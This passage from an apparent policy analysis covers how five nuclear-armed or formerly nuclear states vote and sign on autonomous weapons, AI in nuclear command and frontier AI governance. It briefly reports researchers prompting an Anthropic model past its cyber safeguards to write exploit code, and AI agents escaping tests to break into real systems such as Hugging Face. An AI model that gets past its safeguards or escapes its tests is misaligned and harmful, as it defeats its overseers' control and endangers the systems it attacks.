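| Military AI, 2025 | 167–5–5 | Probably for | Probably for | Against | Against |
| AI in nuclear command, 2025 | 118–9–44 | Abstained | Abstained | Against | Against |

The 2024 entries on autonomous weapons come from the roll-call in the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). "Probably for" means that the state is not on the UN's lists of opponents and abstainers. It could also have missed the vote, as 16 members did on autonomous weapons in December 2025. India is unlikely to have been one of the 16, because it explained its votes on that resolution and on military AI in committee a few weeks earlier, according to Reaching Critical Will. Pakistan had voted for the two previous resolutions on autonomous weapons, so the most likely explanation for its absence from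 the lists is a third vote in favour. For October 2026, the news agency AFP named the five opponents but not the abstainers. The date suggests that AFP was reporting the committee's vote.

India has therefore moved from strong opposition in 2023 to abstention in 2024 and probably to support in 2025. In 2023, it cast the only vote against two paragraphs of the resolution's preamble, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. In one, the Assembly affirmed that international law, including humanitarian and human rights law, applies to autonomous weapons. In the other, it expressed concern that the weapons could start an arms race or make conflict more likely.

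India accepts that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, so it was probably objecting to the mention of human rights law. It also voted against a paragraph about a UN Human Rights Council resolution, but abstained on the paragraphs that called for action, such as one requesting a report from the secretary-general.

### Did India move, or did the resolution?

The resolution changed from year to year, which makes India's votes harder to interpret. In 2023 the Assembly asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views. In 2024 it arranged consultations in New York, open to every UN member. In 2025 it encouraged further exchanges but also called on the convention's parties to complete the elements of an instrument in their own expert group, "with a view to future negotiations". That request placed the drafting in India's preferred forum, so India could support it without giving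 up its main procedural demand.

This explanation works less well for 2024. The New York consultations were the kind of parallel track that India dislikes, yet it stopped voting against the resolution that year. India must have either softened its attitude at least a little or decided that opposing the resolution was not worth being grouped with Russia, Belarus and North Korea, the only states that voted against it.

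A vote for the whole resolution can also hide objections to parts of it. In the full Assembly's 2025 votes, 15 states abstained on one paragraph, about twice as many as abstained on the resolution itself.

Israel moved in the opposite direction. In 2024 it abstained on the autonomous weapons resolution and did not vote against the one on military AI. In 2025 it voted against both. So did the United States, which had supported the autonomous weapons resolution a year earlier, before a new administration took office. According to Pillay, that administration announced in March 2026 that its policy did not prohibit developing or using lethal autonomous weapons. Israel had opposed binding rules for years, so the American change explains the timing of Israel's shift better than any new Israeli view of the weapons.

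North Korea abstained in 2023 and has since voted against all the resolutions in the table, as Russia has. The two countries signed a mutual-defence treaty in June 2024. The timing suggests that North Korea is following its ally, though a single change of vote is weak evidence. South Africa, which gave up its nuclear weapons, voted for the autonomous weapons resolutions of 2023 and 2024. Pakistan's voting has therefore been closer to South Africa's than to that of the other three states that still have nuclear weapons.

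### The summits on responsible military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea also started a series of summits on the responsible military use of AI, at which governments endorse non-binding texts. The second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a *Blueprint for Action* that calls for keeping humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) lists Pakistan among the governments that endorsed it, along with France, Britain and the United States. India and Israel did not endorse it.

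Israel attended the first summit, in The Hague in 2023, but did not endorse the result. It did endorse a separate American declaration on military AI that year. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed the final text, and the United States and China did not.

India objects that such summits multiply the places where governments write rules. Its ambassador Charanjeet Singh told a UN meeting in Geneva in June 2026 that parallel initiatives carried a "real risk of fragmentation", NDTV reported. Singh said smaller groups should support the established UN processes rather than replace them. The concern is reasonable, since competing texts let governments pick the weakest. However, India signed the American-led Artemis Accords, which also stood outside the UN but came with the prospect of space missions. The military AI summits have offered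 India nothing similar, and their texts would draw attention to weapons it is developing.

Pakistan gave up little by endorsing the blueprint, because it is not binding and Pakistan already supported stricter rules. The endorsement also gave Pakistan an easy way to contrast itself with India.

### AI in nuclear command

Nuclear command, control and communications systems warn leaders of an attack, help them decide how to respond and carry their orders to the forces. AI could speed up several of these tasks, for example by finding a missile launch in a stream of satellite data, but it could also report a launch that never happened. Nuclear crises have been rare, so developers have little real data for training or testing such a system.

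On 1 December 2025 the Assembly demanded that states maintain "human control and oversight" over these systems until they eliminate nuclear weapons, the United Nations reported. Of the nine states with nuclear weapons, China, India and Pakistan abstained and the other six voted against the resolution, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* and the UN's list of opponents.

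France, Britain and the United States voted against the resolution, although they had endorsed human control in a joint paper in 2022 and in the Seoul blueprint. Pakistan, which had also endorsed the blueprint, abstained. The votes therefore do not show that these governments want machines to launch nuclear weapons. They may have objected to the scope of the text, to its link with disarmament or to taking instructions from states without nuclear weapons. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3*, from the Indian think tank ORF, also identifies the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states as a limit on what the resolution can achieve.

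Israel had a further reason for caution, because supporting rules for nuclear command might seem to admit that it has nuclear weapons. An abstention would also have avoided that problem, so the American position probably influenced Israel's decision to vote against. North Korea's case is more worrying. A law it adopted in 2022 provides for an automatic nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers its command system. "Automatic" may only mean that officers have their orders in advance, but the law makes it hard for North Korea to promise that a leader will decide on each strike.

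India has since stated its own principle. On 19 October 2026 Manish Tewari, an opposition member of parliament speaking for India, told the First Committee that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans" (The Tribune, *At UN, India says decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with*). India had made a similar statement earlier that year in the Conference on Disarmament. *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI* (Ballawar, 2026) finds that the earlier statement shares the resolution's basic conviction that human judgement must remain central. As recently as October 2025, Su and colleagues had described the Indian discussion as unofficial, carried on by retired officers and academics. The government has therefore adopted a position it had previously left to commentators.

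The principle is narrower than the resolution, because Tewari spoke about the decision to use the weapons, whereas the Assembly wanted human control over the whole system, including warning and communications. India could follow its principle fully and still let software detect an attack, identify the attacker and recommend a response. Su and colleagues warn that people under pressure may come to accept a machine's recommendation without questioning it. In that case, a leader would formally make the decision, but it would be based on a judgement nobody had checked.

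This danger is acute in South Asia because distances are short. In May 2025 India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at Pakistani air bases, one of them near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that Pakistan had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues conclude that Pakistan has a strong incentive to use AI to respond faster, regardless of what it has endorsed at summits. India has reportedly negotiated with Russia to buy long-range warning radars. Su and colleagues found no direct evidence, however, that India's or Pakistan's early-warning system uses AI.

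Khan thinks India and Pakistan could reduce the risk without a wider arms-control agreement. They could publicly repeat that humans will keep control of nuclear launches, set up a hotline for incidents involving drones, and agree not to hack systems close to each other's nuclear command. Their armed forces could also require a second check before an automated air-defence system attacks more targets on an unclear warning. Both governments have already accepted the principle behind the first step, so it should be achievable. But neither could inspect the other's software, and India's 1992 promise to Pakistan about chemical weapons is a poor precedent for relying on unverified assurances.

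### The decision of November 2026

The convention's expert group finished its work in early September 2026. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the Dutch foreign minister announced that its members had reached consensus. The final session made progress on accountability, testing and predictability, according to Pillay. The group did not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty and left that question to the convention's review conference in November.

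Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference start negotiating rules to limit or prevent killing by machines without human control. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had set 2026 as the deadline for starting such talks. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to the Reuters report *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* in Business Standard. Russia's objections to the rules of procedure also forced the chair to cancel some formal meetings.

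The conference ended early on Saturday, 21 November, with members agreeing to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without saying whether it would be binding. The chair, Julien Thoeni of Switzerland, called this a significant achievement. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters it was "disappointing but could have been much worse". Campaigners complained that governments had given themselves two more years while the technology spread.

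The outcome is closest to what India wanted. The work stays in the convention, where India has a veto, and members have not committed to a ban. Pakistan got a date for a text but no promise that the text will prohibit anything. Israel avoided a commitment to binding rules but had to accept that drafting would continue. None of the three blocked the decision, though the consensus rule allowed any of them to do so.

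Some observers and former military officers already say that supporters of a treaty should prepare to negotiate elsewhere, as governments did over landmines. Separate talks could produce stricter rules and would probably finish sooner. But the United States, Russia and Israel would have no reason to join, and India has said for years that it opposes such talks. Such a treaty might still make autonomous weapons less acceptable, but it would not bind several of the armies most likely to use them.

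### How much has India conceded?

India has given up very little so far by making statements about responsibility. In June 2026 Singh told the Geneva meeting that responsibility for the use of force "cannot be transferred to machines". This restated an old agreement, since the guiding principles of 2019, which India helped to write, say almost the same thing about accountability. Russia also accepted those principles and continued to oppose a treaty.

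Other parts of the speech defended India's freedom to develop the technology. Singh asked for "equitable access" to AI for developing countries, warned against stigmatising it, and said talks on autonomous weapons should respect "operational realities". India also presented its own framework for trustworthy AI in defence, built on reliability, safety, transparency, fairness and privacy. The framework could improve how the Indian armed forces test their systems, but India can change or ignore it without breaking any obligation.

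According to News India Times (2026), India said it was ready to turn its no-first-use policy into a multilateral legal arrangement. It made no such offer for the principle that humans should decide on nuclear use. Endorsing that principle gave up no option India was likely to need, since no country is known to want machines to make that decision.

Some evidence points the other way. India is willing to be isolated at the UN, so it could have kept voting against the autonomous weapons resolution. On 2 November 2026, only India and Israel opposed a text by Pakistan and Belarus on regional control of conventional arms, which passed 180 to 2, according to ETV Bharat's *India, Israel Vote Against UNGA Draft On Regional Conventional Arms Control* (2026). India objected to preserving a military balance within a region because its security concerns extend beyond its neighbours. It presumably saw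 less danger in the resolutions on autonomous weapons. India has also let the convention's members start work on an accord with a deadline, three years after voting against a resolution that mainly requested a report.

India has thus changed its diplomacy more than its weapons policy. It has accepted a negotiation, but not yet a limit on any system it owns or is developing. Over the next two years, it will face the narrower question of whether some kinds of autonomy should be illegal. Pillay thinks they should be, and would prohibit any weapon whose use nobody could trace to an accountable commander. India could probably accept that rule, since a commander would be accountable for the use of most weapons it is likely to buy.

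India may find it harder to agree that the rules should be binding. It says voluntary pledges on space weapons are too weak and asks for a treaty. It has preferred voluntary norms for autonomous weapons, although Pillay describes it as open to a legally robust agreement within the convention. About 100 governments are ready to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons now, while a treaty on space weapons is remote.

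## Frontier AI: which agreements these states have joined so far

India has agreed to negotiate about autonomous weapons without accepting any limits on them, and its record on civil AI is similar. Between 2023 and 2026 it signed six international texts on civil AI, none of which restricts what an Indian company or ministry may build. The United States imposed the rule that affected India most. In June 2026 it barred foreigners from two American models, and Indian users lost access to both for nearly three weeks.

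### Models, compute and talent

None of the five states has built a frontier model. American companies make the strongest ones, and Chinese companies make the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

India uses far more frontier AI than it makes. It has the second-largest number of users of Claude, the American company Anthropic's models, according to the Hindustan Times editorial *The switch India doesn't hold*. The government's main programme, the IndiaAI Mission, has ₹10,372 crore (a little over a billion dollars) to spend over five years. The editorial estimates that training one frontier model once costs about the same, and the mission also has to pay for chips, datasets, courses and subsidies.

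Indian developers launched four foundation models under the mission in February 2026 (Das and Aryan, 2026, *US govt's curbs on Anthropic models reignite calls for sovereign AI*). India's larger problem is a lack of compute. The leading laboratories have hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, and some have more than a million, according to estimates in Financial Express' *Anthropic curbs revive sovereign AI debate*. India has far fewer, and experts told the newspaper that catching up would take tens of billions of dollars.

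India has less trouble finding talent, since Indian engineers helped build the American models. But many of them work for foreign companies, and India has little expertise in safety testing. Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, said in October 2026 that India had not produced a single AI safety benchmark (Ayush, 2026, *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks*).

Israel has a strong technology industry for its size. Foreign chip companies design products there, and the Israeli company AI21 Labs has trained its own language models, though not at the frontier. Pakistan and South Africa mostly use foreign models. North Korea cannot legally buy advanced chips because of international sanctions and American export controls.

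### The first summit statements

In November 2023 Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries and the European Union recognised that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised to cooperate and share information, according to the Chartered Institute of Export & International Trade. The signatories saw substantial risks in deliberate misuse and unintended problems of control, Computer Weekly reported. India and Israel signed, as did the United States and China. Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea did not sign, but Britain chose whom to invite, so their absence was not a refusal.

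The follow-up meeting in Seoul in May 2024 produced a more specific text. The signatories agreed that a frontier model could pose severe risks if it gave non-state actors meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. India and Israel signed this text too, but China did not. Because the text concerned non-state actors, signing it raised no question about Israel's own position on chemical weapons.

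The Paris summit of February 2025, which India co-chaired, shifted attention away from catastrophic risk, and its statement was mostly about inclusive and sustainable AI. India, China and South Africa signed it, while the United States and Britain refused. Israel had signed the two earlier texts on severe risks, which the United States supported, but it is not among the Paris signatories listed by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025).

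No signatory of these statements took on a legal duty. The governments set no limits on models, arranged no inspections and agreed on no penalty for ignoring the text. India and Israel had no frontier developers to restrain, so they gave up nothing by signing. Their signatures show that both governments accept in principle that frontier AI could be dangerous, but not that either would accept a rule about it.

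### The American chip tiers of 2025

The United States can restrict other countries' access to compute without their agreement, because American companies design most of the chips used to train frontier models. In January 2025, in its last week in office, the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced chips almost freely, while China, Russia, North Korea and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy none. Every other country was capped at roughly 50,000 advanced chips over three years, though small orders did not count and trusted companies could apply for more. The rule also restricted exports of the weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) of the most advanced closed models.

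India, Pakistan, Israel and South Africa were all in the middle tier. This was a setback for India after its admission to three export-control groups, because the rule again treated it the same as Pakistan. Israel was in that tier despite decades of close military cooperation with the United States.

The tiers mostly followed American alliances, and a country's nuclear record had no visible effect on its tier. South Africa, which had given up its weapons, faced the same cap as three states that had kept theirs. Among the NPT's recognised nuclear powers, Britain and France were in the top tier and Russia and China in the bottom one.

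The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with it, so the caps on middle-tier countries never took effect. It did not publish replacement tiers, which left those governments without any written standard for what they could buy.

### The New Delhi summit

India hosted the next summit in February 2026, the first in the series held in a developing country. The official themes were people, planet and progress, according to ETV Bharat's *US Announces New 'Pax Silica' Initiative With 8 Nations* (2025). India wanted to talk more about how poorer countries could get and use AI than about how to restrain the companies that build it.

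In the summit's voluntary declaration, governments took note of a non-binding charter on wider access to basic AI resources. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* also highlights the declaration's account of the demand for AI skills in developing countries. The declaration does not require anyone to supply chips, models or money, so it gives poorer countries no claim to the technology, just as the Bletchley Declaration gave no one a claim to its safety.

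The declaration matches a position India has held since the 1960s, that rules on a dangerous technology should not lock in existing inequalities. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) describes India as consistently arguing that governments must not use AI rules to freeze the capability gap. In *AI is now a great-power game. That poses a test for India*, the columnist Raja Mohan writes that the idea found considerable support in New Delhi. He adds that China can offer developing countries a much larger package of models, hardware and infrastructure.

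### The cut-off of June 2026

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations that would use it to find and fix software weaknesses. This restricted programme, Project Glasswing, had no Indian members at first. Nasscom, India's software industry association, reportedly complained that Indian companies maintain code used worldwide, and Anthropic then admitted some Indian organisations, according to The Tech Portal's *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2* (2026).

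On 12 June 2026, the US government issued an export control order covering Anthropic's models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order applied to all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it shut down both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called this the first known US use of export controls on a specific frontier model.

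The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software weaknesses and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), many weaker models could find the same weaknesses, and every model the company tested could produce the same demonstration. If so, the method gave attackers little they did not already have. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this conclusion, but it still trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, and government testers judged the safeguards extraordinarily strong.

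On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back online worldwide the next day. Foreign members of Project Glasswing had to wait longer for Mythos 5 because Anthropic was still coordinating their access with the government.

Financial Express' *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* reported in July that Washington had kept its restrictions on Mythos 5, which conflicts with Anthropic's statement that the controls had ended. Both accounts could be true if the formal order had ended but the company would not expand access without official approval. For an Indian bank or ministry, the effect was the same as if the order were still in force.

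The immediate damage in India was limited. The Hindustan Times editorial conceded that nothing had collapsed and that programmers had good substitutes. Security companies lost more. An executive at one of them told Das and Aryan that banks had been designing automatic tests around the new models and would have to return to slower methods, which could lengthen repairs from hours to weeks. The shutdown lasted 19 days, while the earlier denial of nuclear and rocket technology lasted decades, and the order was not directed at India.

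The halt in access mattered more politically. Aakrit Vaish, who runs an Indian AI investment platform, had often defended the idea of national AI models by asking what would happen if the United States cut off access, but he had not expected to see it happen so soon, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic halts access to new AI models after US order* (2026). Sridhar Vembu, the founder of the software company Zoho, wanted the government to steer organisations towards smaller models, both Indian ones and Chinese open-weight ones. He thought the government had better uses for tens of billions of dollars than a frontier model.

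### What the United States promised India

S. Krishnan, the senior official in India's electronics and IT ministry, raised the cut-off with American officials in Washington on 25 June, while the order was still in force. He described their answer slightly differently in two interviews that day. In one, he said that access to technology, "once it is provided, will not be cut off", and that he took this as an assurance (Seth, 2026, *US assures India over AI 'kill switch' as 'Pax Silica' expands*). In the other, he said the Americans would make sure that "for trusted partners, access will not be an issue" (ANI, 2026, *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability*).

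These are different promises. In Seth's version, India keeps whatever it already has. The promise in the ANI report holds only while the United States considers India a trusted partner. Neither version obliges the United States to give India a new model. Both come from an Indian official's account of a conversation, and the American government has not published a text to check them against.

Five days later, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, lifted the controls in a letter to Anthropic. According to Hindustan Times' *Why the US restricted & then restored Anthropic's most powerful AI models*, Lutnick reserved the right to impose a licence requirement again if circumstances changed or if the company broke its commitments. India could therefore lose access because of a dispute between Anthropic and the US government. Anthropic and the government had already been quarrelling for months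 over the military use of Claude. The government can also limit access less formally. In the same month, OpenAI delayed the full release of a model at the government's request.

When India sought a guarantee of reactor fuel in 2006, it could offer inspections in return. It offered nothing comparable for access to Claude, and it has no obvious way to respond if the United States cuts off its access to a model.

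The Indian government has acted as if the assurance might fail. Krishnan said in July that his ministry would not wait for admission to Project Glasswing and was testing critical software with other models, which he considered 60 to 70 per cent as capable as Mythos. The ministry also sped up work on Indian models. A lawyer and an industry adviser told the Financial Express that India should ask for published criteria or a fixed tier instead of case-by-case approval.

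Some restricted access has since reached India. In November 2026 Data Ingenious, a software company in Jaipur, announced that it could use Mythos 5.2, the successor model, through Anthropic's verification programme. The Tech Portal noted that the company did not say which uses its approval covers. One company's press release is also poor evidence of how many others have been approved.

### Pax Silica and its Chinese rival

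Krishnan was in Washington for a summit of Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure the supply of what AI depends on, from minerals and energy to chips and models. The State Department launched it in December 2025. The eight partners named at the start included Israel but not India, although India's partners in the Quad, the United States, Japan and Australia, all took part. India signed two months later, during the New Delhi summit, when Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, presented the group as a defence against economic coercion, according to Lokmat Times' *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency*.

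The *Pax Silica Declaration*, the members' founding text, contains almost no firm commitments. Signatories "encourage" joint projects, "seek" secure networks and "intend" to cooperate more closely on security. The promise most important to India concerns access to the full range of AI technology, which signatories will only "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to. India had been a signatory for four months when the United States ordered its access cut off. The order did not break the declaration, because a promise to try leaves room for exceptions, but membership did give India a convenient occasion to complain.

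At the June summit, 35 countries signed another declaration, on opportunities from AI. Helberg said its main idea was that governments should not see AI mainly "through the lens of restriction", according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). Foreigners were still barred from Fable 5 that day. A State Department representative told the newspaper that American technological dominance was compatible with protecting critical technologies.

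On 15 November 2026 ten members, including India and Israel, signed the San Francisco Declaration. In the text, printed in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), the signatories agree to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure. They call a technology sensitive if a hostile buyer or thief could use it to gain a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or too much economic power. Critical infrastructure includes the ports, power supplies and data networks that AI supply chains depend on. The signatories also resolved to set up working groups and proposed five, including one on security and resilience.

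The San Francisco Declaration does not name China or oblige India to refuse a sale to anyone. According to a Financial Times report summarised in The Tribune's *India joins US-led declaration to safeguard AI supply chains*, the signatories want to draw up a joint list of technologies that need more protection. A joint list would make Pax Silica more like an export-control group and, as in such groups, would depend on national law. The declaration aims to keep AI away from rivals, and does not require developers to test their models or governments to report accidents.

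Signing is a notable change for India, which spent decades as a target of technology denial and has now endorsed, in general terms, withholding sensitive technology from hostile states. It was a smaller change for Israel. Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* reports that Erez Askal, the head of Israel's national AI directorate, described the aim as "Collaborative Sovereignty", in which allies protect their technology together. The idea fits Israel's existing reliance on the United States.

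Critics call Pax Silica unfocused and centred on the United States, and Bean concedes that it has produced few tangible results. One early project, a system to speed up shipments of AI goods, starts in Panama, and India is among the countries being considered for the second phase. A bilateral agreement with Washington could have provided most of what India has gained so far.

China's rival group is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation (WAICO). China proposed it in July 2025, and governments signed the founding agreement in Shanghai a year later. Foreign minister Ishaq Dar signed for Pakistan, which had endorsed the plan when its prime minister visited China in May. According to Dawn (2026), the foreign office said Pakistan wanted to help "bridge the global AI divide" and promote equitable access to the technology. South Africa is also a founding member.

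Signing an agreement that creates an organisation is a firmer legal step than endorsing a declaration, since members normally accept the organisation's rules and may have to contribute money. But Pakistan's announcement was about access and development, and the foreign office mentioned no duty to test or restrict models. The practical benefit is also uncertain, because any country can download China's open-weight models without joining WAICO. Indian companies are already considering models such as Qwen and GLM-5.2 because they are cheap and the US government cannot cut off access to them. Pakistan may hope for Chinese chips, data centres and training, since China helped with its lunar satellite, but the foreign office announced none of these at the signing.

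India has stayed out of WAICO. In September 2026, at the New Delhi summit of BRICS, a group of large developing economies, Xi Jinping invited the members to join WAICO and proposed an open-source AI community for BRICS. In the Indian Express article *In great powers' AI race, New Delhi's place will depend on capabilities*, a former Indian ambassador to China expects India to keep refusing to join because WAICO serves Chinese aims. The ambassador advises the government to keep Chinese models out of official systems, but doubts it could stop private companies from using them for low-risk products.

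India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa had already split the same way over lunar exploration. Their relations with China made India's and Pakistan's choices predictable. South Africa has no comparable military reason to join a Chinese group, and it is also the only one of the four to have signed the most far-reaching proposal on frontier safety.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

On 21 September 2026, just before the annual meeting of world leaders at the UN, the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway published a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). That summer, AI agents had escaped from tests and broken into real computer systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The statement calls for companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation,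 and for governments to agree on common standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when models reach certain capabilities.

The first signatories were 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission, among them President Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa. None of the nine nuclear-armed states was on the list, which remained open to others. The Jakarta Post named the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India among the absentees.

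The Call is less strict than the word "mandatory" suggests. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that it creates no agency, no testing regime and no definition of the capabilities that would trigger a meeting. Signatories do not have to make testing compulsory at home. South Africa has no frontier developer, so the proposed tests would apply to foreign companies. Signing is consistent with the country's long support for disarmament and international inspection, but unlike dismantling its bombs, it has not yet required South Africa to give anything up.

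The table shows which of the main texts and groups four of the five states have joined. North Korea, the fifth, signed none of the summit statements and does not belong to Pax Silica.

| State | Bletchley 2023 and Seoul 2024 | Paris 2025 | Club | Call for Control, first signatories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Signed both | Signed | Pax Silica (February 2026) | No |
| Israel | Signed both | Did not sign | Pax Silica (founder) | No |
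| Pakistan | Signed neither | Did not sign | WAICO (founder) | No |
| South Africa | Signed neither | Signed | WAICO (founder) | Yes |

According to the Tribune, India did not sign the Call because it wanted to keep its options open. Loyalty to the United States does not fully explain India's absence, since at least eight members of Pax Silica, among them Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, signed even though President Trump opposed new restrictions on AI. Indian officials could have found something to like in the Call, which says that stronger oversight must not widen the gap between countries in access to AI.

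France, which had also stayed out at first, led a separate initiative. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web (2026), they promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Its main advantage over the September statement is that companies signed it, because developers can run tests themselves, while most of the governments that signed in September could only ask for them.

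### The US–China dialogue and the fear of two-power rules

The United States and China prefer to discuss frontier AI with each other. On 20 September 2026 their senior economic officials talked for about eight hours in New York. Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, to hold another exchange by November, and to open a channel for reporting incidents. They could not agree on a term for the subject, which the American summary calls "super intelligence" and the Chinese summary calls "artificial intelligence".

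The channel doesn't oblige either country to report anything in particular. The Tribune compares it with the telephone link Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, and notes that those two governments at least knew what a nuclear incident looked like. Nobody has published a definition of an AI incident or said how serious one must be to require a report. When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

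Indian commentators welcome anything that makes an accident less likely, but worry that stability between the two leading AI powers could lead to discriminatory controls on other countries. Raja Mohan recalls that the United States and the Soviet Union also negotiated to reduce the danger to themselves, and that their rules then applied to everyone else. The former ambassador also warns of such controls and wants India to take part in the arrangements for reporting incidents. The Tribune urges India to influence the definitions of "incident" and "capability threshold" before the two powers settle them.

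The NPT is a precedent for collusion between the United States and China on AI, because the United States and the Soviet Union drafted it together despite their rivalry. But those two shared a clear aim of stopping other states from getting nuclear weapons. The United States and China disagree on export controls and open-weight models, and they compete to sell AI to the same countries. Raja Mohan expects this competition to limit collusion and give India some leverage.

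The evidence so far suggests that unilateral US restrictions are a more immediate danger than joint rules. Neither the New York talks nor the Washington summit produced any restriction on a third country. The United States imposed the June cut-off without consulting China or its own partners in Pax Silica, and India would have been just as exposed to it if the dialogue had never begun.

The Indian government shares the commentators' main demand. Sudeep Shrivastava, the chief operating officer of the IndiaAI Mission, said in October that safety rules should come from a process that includes India and other countries, not from the United States and China alone. He also called for proper regulation and mentioned Mythos and the attack on Hugging Face. However, the September Call had proposed such a process a few weeks earlier, within the UN and open to every member, and India had not signed it.

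## What explains the choices across the cases

India's refusal to sign the Call for Control is one of several puzzling choices. India also rejected an unequal nuclear treaty but later applied to join unequal supplier groups. Pakistan blocks a ban on making bomb material but campaigns for a ban on autonomous weapons. An explanation that fits one of these choices may not fit the others, so each explanation needs testing against all of them.

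### Six claims and how they score

Diplomats and scholars offer six main explanations. An explanation is useful only if a country's decision could prove it wrong, so each appears here as a firm claim.

1. Unequal rules: a state refuses agreements that give it fewer rights than others, and accepts those with the same rules for everyone.
2. Rivalry: a state refuses agreements that would make a rival's lead permanent, and accepts those that would not.
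3. Denial and access: refusing a state technology pushes it out of a regime, and offering it access draws it in.
4. Inspection: a state accepts inspectors only where they would see little that it needs to hide.
5. Own capability: a state stays out until it has secured the weapon in question, and then joins.
6. Status and home politics: a state joins when this raises its standing abroad or pleases people at home, and refuses when it would do the opposite.

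The table applies these claims to 14 decisions. "Fits" and "Against" are based on both what a government did and its known reasons. "Open" means the evidence is missing or mixed, and a dash means the claim does not apply.

| Decision | Unequal rules | Rivalry | Denial and access | Inspection | Own capability | Status and home politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India refuses the NPT | Fits | Fits | Against | Open | Fits | Fits |
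| Pakistan stays out of the NPT | Against | Fits | Open | Open | Fits | Fits |
| Israel stays out of the NPT | Open | Against | Open | Fits | — | Against |
| North Korea joins the NPT, then leaves | Against | Against | Fits | Open | Against | Open |
| South Africa disarms and joins the NPT | Against | Fits | Open | Fits | Against | Open |
| India blocks the test ban | Against | Fits | — | — | Fits | Fits |
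| India joins the chemical convention | Fits | Fits | Open | Against | Against | Fits |
| Pakistan joins the chemical convention | Fits | Fits | Open | Against | Open | Against |
| Israel stays out of the chemical convention | Against | Fits | Against | Fits | Open | Open |
| Pakistan blocks the fissile material cut-off | Against | Fits | Open | Open | Against | Open |
| India makes the nuclear deal and joins three export-control groups | Against | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
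| India abstains on the missile-test pledge | Against | Fits | — | — | Against | Open |
| Pakistan seeks a ban on autonomous weapons | Fits | Fits | — | — | Against | Open |
| India signs Pax Silica but not the Call for Control | Against | Open | Open | — | — | Open |

### Unequal rules

The claim that states refuse regimes because the rules are unequal has the weakest support, with nine decisions against it. North Korea and South Africa joined the NPT on its unequal terms, and Pakistan offered to. India joined export-control groups that treat outsiders worse than members, and later an AI group whose leading member decides who gets the technology. In the other four decisions, a state refused rules that were the same for everyone.

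Indian and Pakistani diplomats would dispute two of those four, the test ban and the cut-off. They argue that the same terms would have been unequal in practice because the countries were in very different positions. The argument is reasonable, but it changes the claim from unequal terms to unequal effects. The unequal effect they complain about is nearly always another country's lead, so their claim is hard to distinguish from the one about rivalry.

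India's reversal on supplier groups is the clearest evidence that inequality alone does not keep it out of a regime. According to Sood, India argued at the UN throughout the 1980s for negotiated, non-discriminatory treaties instead of export controls agreed among like-minded countries. Three decades later, it joined three of the groups that set such controls.

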